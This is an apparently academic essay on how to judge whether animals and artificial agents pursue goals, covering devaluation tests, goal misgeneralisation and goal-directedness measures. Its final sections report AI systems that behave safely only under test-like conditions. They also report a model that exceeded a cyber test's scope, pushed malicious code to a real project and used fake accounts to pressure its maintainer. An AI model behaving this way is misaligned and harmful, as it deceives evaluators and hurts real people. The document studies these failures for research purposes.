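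Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, accept that no single experiment is decisive. For example, an experimenter might train hungry rats to work for sugar solution, then make them thirsty and find that they work no differently. She might conclude that they don't act from a desire for the sugar solution. That conclusion could be wrong, because the rats' work does change if they have previously had sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. They may need to learn what the sugar solution is worth to them when thirsty.

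But Heyes and Dickinson think intentional explanations should be open to failure despite the danger of such mistakes. Someone who can always add another belief to save an explanation could also give an intentional explanation of why sunflowers turn to the sun. Heyes and Dickinson therefore want scientists and philosophers to say under what conditions they would give up such an explanation.

Allen and Bekoff replied more specifically that approaching still led to food on roughly 30% of trials, and that this was perhaps enough to keep the chicks believing that it worked. People likewise don't stop believing that a light switch works the first time the bulb fails to come on.

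In response, Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food. The pigeon pecked at the stimulus, although it didn't have to. They then arranged for any pecking to cancel the food. The pigeon's behaviour went through a cycle:

1. It pecked and got no food.
2. Since the stimulus no longer signalled food, it stopped pecking.
3. Because it had stopped, food followed the stimulus again.
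4. It went back to pecking, and lost the food again.

The pigeon completed two full cycles in 40 trials. Its pecking recovered after it had got food by *not* pecking, and no peck brought food. This is evidence against the idea that occasional success maintained a belief that pecking brought food, because the pecking should then have recovered after pecks that brought food.

This is strong evidence against a rational explanation of the pigeon's pecking, and it supports a Pavlovian explanation of the behaviour of the Brelands' pigs. It is less decisive for the chicks, because some of them occasionally snatched a beakful of food during the chase. But the five chicks that never got past the nearest starting position succeeded in only about 9% of trials, and the more active of them still chased the cup repeatedly. Allen and Bekoff's suggestion does not explain those chicks' behaviour very well,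 though a young chick might need more than a hundred trials to lose a belief that had been right everywhere else.

They also denied that a belief has to affect behaviour through rational inference. A predator's "search image" of its prey, for example, might represent something even if the predator's behaviour fails both tests. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could distinguish such an image from a state that represents nothing to the animal. They add that evolution can make an animal's behaviour look rational in its usual surroundings even if the animal does not reason, so experimenters need to test it in situations where its usual behaviour stops working.

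Their answer seems right about what can count as evidence, but it leaves open the possibility that some animals have beliefs these tests can't detect. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, suggests another possible kind of evidence, which is that an animal distinguishes how things appear from how they are. He reports that male vervet monkeys were less aggressive to an infant when they could see its mother watching. After a few experiences with a one-way mirror that had hidden the mother, the males spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant. This is only an anecdote, but if careful experiments confirmed it, it would be some reason to think that the males suspected they were being watched.

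### Definitions or evidence

A behaviourist might adopt these tests and define belief and desire by them. As with the paint test, she can describe the results without intentional language. She can say that the rat presses less after the pellets have been paired with illness, and also after free pellets have been given so that pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely.

But Heyes and Dickinson can't treat the tests as definitions and also say that the tests are sometimes wrong. In their example, the thirsty rats seem to fail the desire test because they haven't yet learned what the sugar is worth to them. If failing the test just meant lacking the desire, the experimenter couldn't be wrong to conclude from the failure that the rats lack it.

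Allen compares this kind of research with early chemistry. Chemists identified samples of gold by their colour, density and other observable properties before anyone knew about atomic structure. They would have been wrong to define gold by these properties, because gold might have come in more than one form. Similarly, psychologists can use devaluation and degradation to sort behaviour without first agreeing on what a belief is.

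Both tests rely on the assumption that a rat that wants something will tend to do what it believes will get it. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, finds the same circle between beliefs and desires in animals that Dennett found with the man under the tree. The tests reduce this problem by changing one thing at a time. In devaluation, the experimenter has given the rat no new evidence about what the lever does, so she has a good reason to attribute the drop in pressing to a change in what the rat wants. In degradation, she tries to change what the rat has reason to believe about the lever while keeping the food's value the same.

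A different mechanism might explain the result without this assumption. Perhaps the rat has come to associate pressing the lever with the pellets, and the pellets with illness, so that when it begins to press, it feels disgust and stops. With a few additions, such a chain of associations might also account for degradation. We can't learn enough from these tests about what beliefs are to decide whether the chain amounts to a belief and a desire. But it still involves the outcome, unlike a habit of pressing at the sight of the lever.

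### Food, this food, or relief from hunger

These tests can also show more precisely which outcome an animal acts for. In Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats pressed a lever less when they had acquired an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing than when they had acquired an aversion to another food. If they had been pressing just to get something edible, it shouldn't have mattered which food they had an aversion to, so their goal was more specific.

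Relief from hunger also doesn't seem to have been the goal. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on their pressing in a test without food unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. A rat pressing to relieve its hunger should have pressed less as soon as it was less hungry.

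Balleine and colleagues report that changes like this immediately affected how often rats pushed open the panel to the food, even when they had no effect on lever pressing. This suggests that the rats didn't keep pressing because they had failed to notice the change. A better explanation is that they had learned, while hungry, how good the pellets were, and pressed on that basis until they learned otherwise. They wanted something like the pellets as they had learned to value them.

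An experimenter could also test whether the rat was pressing for the pellets' flavour or their nourishment. She could put the flavour in plain water, make the rat averse to it, and see whether the rat then pressed less for the pellets. If it did, it had been pressing at least partly for the flavour. Separating the flavour from the pleasure of tasting it would be harder, because anything that spoils one tends to spoil the other.

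Allen thinks this is no reason to give up describing what animals believe. We associate the word "squirrel" with many ideas that a dog can't, such as that squirrels are related to rats. But researchers who know what a dog can tell apart can leave out these associations by describing its belief at greater length.

### Habits in people

Psychologists have found it hard to repeat Adams's overtraining result with people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits by training people for longer. Their participants still adjusted when the outcome's value changed after extended practice.

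People do have habits, but an experiment may fail to produce one because it is too short or because it encourages people to think about what they are doing. It is also much easier to tell a person than a rat that a reward has lost its value. Still, these failures count against assuming, without a devaluation test, that a response is a habit because someone has made it many times in training.

People can also meet a performance criterion and then fail the test. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals with psychosis* (2022), participants learned that tilting a vending machine left or right produced different snacks. They had to answer six questions in a row correctly, which showed that they had learned which action produced which snack. The experimenters then told them that one snack was worth fewer credits and let them tilt the machine without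 seeing any results. Some participants did not clearly favour the action for the more valuable snack. They might have forgotten which action produced it, or remembered but failed to use what they knew.

Devaluation remains a standard test. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), a review, treats it as the hallmark of behaviour controlled by a goal, but requires that the animal not perform the action even on the first occasion after the outcome has lost its value. A rat that drops from twenty presses a minute for pellets to five therefore fails. On the view that goals and habits can control the same action, the rat had been pressing partly for the pellets, and habit alone produces the remaining five presses.

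## Judging whether an artificial learner has acquired a goal

A computer program can earn a high score without pursuing the outcome that earns it, just as a rat can meet a performance criterion for lever pressing without pressing to get the pellets. The standard of success is at least clear for a program, because computer scientists include it in the definition of learning. In a 1997 textbook, Tom Mitchell wrote that a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, according to a measure P, improves with that experience.

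The designer chooses P. If P is the proportion of chess games won, a program that wins more games over time is learning. If the designer wants an easy opponent for children and makes P the proportion of games lost, the same program is getting worse. As with the criterion for the T-maze, neither verdict depends on whether the learner has a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of AI agents (programs that act in an environment with some independence), also treats learning as the ability to improve performance and modify behaviour, and goal-directed behaviour as a separate dimension.

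### Two goals with one score

A program starts on square 4 of a row of seven squares and can move left or right. The designer puts a coin on square 7 and awards a point when the program reaches the coin. The program soon learns to move right three times.

If the designer had awarded the point for reaching the right-hand end instead, every run would have earned the same score. The program might have learned to head for the coin or just to head right, and the designer can find out only by moving the coin.

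| Position of the coin | Program that heads for the coin | Program that heads right |
|---|---|---|
| Square 7 | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Square 5 | Gets the coin | Gets the coin on the way past |
| Square 1 | Gets the coin | Misses the coin |

She learns nothing from some moves, such as putting the coin on square 5. If she puts it at random on any square except the starting one, the program that heads right will still get it half the time, even though getting the coin is not its goal.

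*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. The T-maze has the same ambiguity when every run starts from the south.

### What behaviour leaves open

The designer's rule for awarding points is called a reward function, and training a program to collect more reward is called reinforcement learning. Some researchers do the reverse and try to infer a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever the researcher sees.

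Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If the designer gives two points for the coin instead of one, the best way to behave stays the same. The ambiguity between the coin and the right-hand end does matter, but she can resolve it by observing the program in more environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains ambiguous for several kinds of data, even when the data is unlimited. It also examines how much the ambiguity matters for different uses of the inferred reward, since the same actions may be best under two different rewards.

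There is a worse problem if the researcher doesn't know how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Three of their explanations would fit a program that always moves right:

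- It gets a reward for each move to the right, and always takes the move with the highest reward.
- It gets a penalty for each move to the right, and always takes the move with the lowest reward.
- It gets no reward for anything, and its planner produces moves to the right regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goal. Some explanations that get the goal wrong are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation adds almost no complexity and still fits the behaviour, although it turns everything the agent wants into something it doesn't want. Simplicity also depends on the language the explanation is written in, so their argument applies only to "reasonable" computer languages, and nobody has settled which ones those are. They conclude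 that researchers have to assume something about the agent's rationality or its reward that they can't get from observation.

The conclusion matters most to someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf, such as the designer of a machine meant to give people what they want. It matters less to a researcher who only wants to predict behaviour, because all three explanations would give her the same predictions if she knew what the program would do in every situation. In practice she has seen the program in only a few situations, and she extrapolates by assuming that it is fairly competent at getting something. Psychologists make the same assumption when they infer what a rat wants from what it does.

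### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that a trained program can keep its skills in new conditions but use them to pursue the wrong outcome. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

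When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it could still navigate the level. This is goal misgeneralisation. The reward function rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted, so it was not at fault. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain the problem, and distinguishes it from cases in which developers specify the wrong goal.

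As in the row of seven squares, the agent sometimes got the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it was pursuing the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to train agents that found coins anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner until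 the region in which the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

The coin experiment doesn't identify the agent's goal as precisely as the phrase "reach the end" suggests. The agent might have been heading for the wall, since the wall was always there too. To find out, Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall with one the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. So it had learned something more like a direction than a place, and an experimenter who studied only ordinary levels could easily have got this wrong.

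In another game, the agent learned to pursue what had been a means to the reward. It had to collect keys to open chests, but only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it was always worth picking up another key. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

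### The same ambiguity in larger models

Later experiments suggest that what a learner pursues in new conditions depends on its whole training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned to pursue a single object, such as a red cross. The other 96 learned to pursue one object and then a second. Brown and Young then had every agent choose between the objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

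Agents that had learned two goals in sequence remained attracted to features of the first, even when those features were irrelevant to the second. If the goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's preferences considerably.

Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their own mazes. After training an agent to reach a yellow line, they made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Evidently, a designer can't assume that an agent will respond to the feature she considers most important.

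Language models can have the same ambiguity. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained certain cheese preferences. The first copy's documents explained them by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences, for instance for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the cheese conversations alone.

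Reinforcement learning isn't necessary either. *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the research by Shah and colleagues, mentions Gopher, a language model that had to learn to evaluate expressions from a few examples in its prompt. It asked redundant questions, apparently because it had learned to ask questions as part of the task.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues found that training a language model to behave badly on one narrow task could make it behave badly on unrelated ones (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). They trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave objectionable answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no such answers. The trained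 model's score for writing insecure code was therefore a very incomplete measure of what it had learned, although its answers don't show that it had acquired a goal of enslaving anyone.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

To identify goal misgeneralisation, researchers have to tell an agent that competently goes to the wrong place from one that is malfunctioning. Langosco and colleagues tried a formal method for this in a small grid world. They calculated how probable each path would be if the agent were trying to reach some square, and how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule with no destination. The method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent was pursuing a destination when it reliably went to where the goal used to be, and about 7% when it had memorised a route and got stuck after starting from somewhere else.

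*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, "maximum entropy goal-directedness", builds on Dennett's intentional stance and is based on how well a supposed goal predicts a system's choices. The measure requires a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it would be for the system.

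In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on one side or the other at random. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps.

1. Predict the mouse's choices by chance, giving each direction a probability of 1/2. The average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does is ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69.
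2. Predict the choices by supposing that the mouse is after the cheese, with whatever level of competence fits best. Here that means an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, and the average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0. "Maximum entropy" refers to the second step, where the imagined cheese-seeker is as random as its level of success allows, so that the prediction doesn't depend on other assumptions about its behaviour.

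A mouse that *avoided* the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because its choices would depend on the cheese just as much, and the measure detects that dependence. MacDermott and colleagues say researchers could give such a mouse a negative score if they prefer.

A researcher first has to decide which outcomes to measure. Suppose a mouse goes left every time. If she measures whether it gets the cheese, it scores 0, since it gets the cheese only half the time. If she measures whether it ends up on the left, it scores 0.69. She also has to decide what counts as one of the mouse's choices, and she needs to be able to run other strategies in the same environment.

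An observer doesn't have to guess the system's exact utility function. She can specify a large family of utility functions and search for the one that best predicts the system's choices. But the family must exclude functions that reward the system for taking particular actions. Otherwise, any system that behaves predictably can get a perfect score for goal-directedness just by doing what it does. This is why MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little.

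The search can also find a goal that nobody intended. MacDermott and colleagues used a grid of 4 by 10 squares and widened the target from one square to as many as four. As the target got wider, programs that played perfectly scored lower against the official reward, because success was easier to achieve by accident. But when the researchers searched for a utility function, the scores stayed high. The programs always went to the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the official reward did. The programs had taken the shortest way to succeed, so this result doesn't show that their goal was limited to those squares.

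This measure can't resolve the ambiguity in the row of seven squares, because reaching the coin and reaching the end get the same score while the coin stays on square 7. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the measure applies only to the conditions in which someone has observed the system, and suggest that a true goal might be one that keeps predicting behaviour when conditions change. Testing for such a goal would require the researcher to choose which conditions to change, as Tolman and his critics did with the maze.

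Even then, prediction has limits. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assumed that an agent acts on some internal model of the world, and derived bounds on how well an observer who knows only the agent's past behaviour could predict its actions in new environments (*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*).

### Is the number objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Their main reason is the familiar one that the same behaviour fits many goals. For example, a mouse that eats a piece of cheese may have the goal of eating that piece or of eating any cheese. If the mouse were competing with another, its best move would depend on what it expected the other to do, and calculating that move would soon become impractical. In their view, a goal-directedness score measures only how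 well a researcher's model fits the system, and several models may fit equally well.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less of a problem than they suggest. In one, there is no cheese in the grid, so every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the definition counts any mouse as directed towards the missing cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives all such mice a score of 0, the same as for a mouse that moves at random. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest score available, but that hardly makes it evidence of a goal. The more serious problem is that a mouse searching desperately for the missing cheese would also score 0, as would Scheffler's knight searching for the Holy Grail. MacDermott and colleagues can only reply that a low score means a lack of evidence, and doesn't show that there is no goal.

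The best reply to the main argument is that a measurement can be relative to a choice and still be objective. A train passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we have chosen, we can be right or wrong about it. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the mouse's options and the utility function should both get 0.19. They can also test whether a goal they identified in one set of mazes predicts what happens in another.

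In one good example, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, based on some of the agent's choices, and used the scores to predict choices they had left out. They correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of cases. Nothing in the training required these preferences to be consistent, so the accuracy is evidence about the agents. But it doesn't show that the agents value objects for being crosses or for being red. They might be responding to something that goes along with these properties, such as how many coloured pixels an object contains.

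Rajcic and Søgaard don't entirely reject this kind of reply. They are "amenable" to treating the measures as useful tools, provided researchers are open about their assumptions, but they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. Researchers would still have to decide which behaviour to look for in the simulations, so this approach doesn't avoid the problem Rajcic and Søgaard raise.

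### Looking inside

Researchers might be able to avoid choosing a goal in advance by looking inside the system. This is difficult with a rat, but they can record everything that happens in an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, and rerun it from exactly the same state.

Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of this too, because different systems could pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the general approach. As they admit, the kind of program they used may have caused the failure, and most researchers look at what a network does while it processes an input, rather than at its settings alone.

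Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to move through grids towards a goal square, one step at a time. They gave the model the whole grid as text. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from completely open to mazes.

The model made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it had to fetch a key to open a locked door, it reached the goal in every trial. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. When two equally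 short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key about 67% of the time.

The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity and trained a small network, called a probe, to identify what was on each square from that activity. The probe got roughly 70% of squares right. On large grids it usually couldn't find the exact position of the model or the goal, but on average it was less than two squares out. They trained a second kind of probe to predict the model's moves. Using activity from just after the model had finished reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was much worse at predicting several moves in a row.

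Arghal and colleagues also compare the model's moves with the map that the probe reconstructed. If the model's map is inaccurate, a move that looks wrong on the real grid might be right on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

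This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Overall, the real grid accounted for about 87% of the model's moves and the reconstructed map for 82.5%. The researchers think the map did worse because the probe had to choose a single position for the model and the goal. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions for each, the map accounted for more moves than the real grid. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct, so some improvement was inevitable. A wrong map will also account for some wrong moves by chance. The 57.9% would be more convincing if maps with the same number of errors in random places accounted for far fewer of the wrong moves.

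It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe found. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activity in all layers at once and at particular places in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect.

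Internal and behavioural evidence conflict more clearly in Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment. Their agent had one part that chose its moves and another, called the critic, that estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference to them. If the researchers had looked only at the critic, they might have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But the part that chose the moves took the agent straight through the wall whenever it could.

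Internal evidence can therefore correct a conclusion drawn from behaviour, and vice versa, but researchers still have to choose what to look for. Arghal and colleagues trained their map probe to classify each square as the agent, the goal, a wall, an open square, or padding outside the grid. This probe could not have revealed that the model was drawn to keys. They learned that from the model's behaviour, after they thought to put a key in the grid.

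The label "goal" also came from the researchers. It marks the square they told the model to reach, but a model trying to avoid that square would need to track it just as closely. When they judged the model's moves against the reconstructed map, they again assumed that it was trying to reach the square.

A probe's results can even have the same ambiguity they are supposed to resolve. If a researcher trains a probe to detect where CoinRun's coin is, using only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, it may learn to detect the end of the level instead. To find out, she would have to move the coin, just as she would in a behavioural test. Internal evidence is more useful when it suggests a test, or when she can alter the network and see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

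### Systems that recognise a test

Behavioural tests are informative only if the system acts in them roughly as it would elsewhere. Experimenters who test a rat without food want it to treat the test like any other session. A language model may pick up signs that somebody is testing it and act differently as a result.

It may learn to do this from its training. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. The models learned to behave safely in conditions that resembled a test, but not in others. If auditors write formally and ordinary users don't, a model that refuses all harmful requests will get the same score from the auditors as one that refuses only formally written ones, just as going for the coin and going for the right-hand end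 earned the same score.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

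Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation doesn't seem to explain all its attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

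Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic restarted the models from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated. We can't tell which from the attack rate alone, because both explanations predict fewer attacks during an evaluation.

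Moore and Stuttard had a similar problem with cats that rubbed against a rod, and solved it by seeing what the cats did when nobody was in sight. Evaluators can similarly try to remove the signs of a test, but the more realistic they make the test, the harder it is to be sure that nobody outside it can get hurt.
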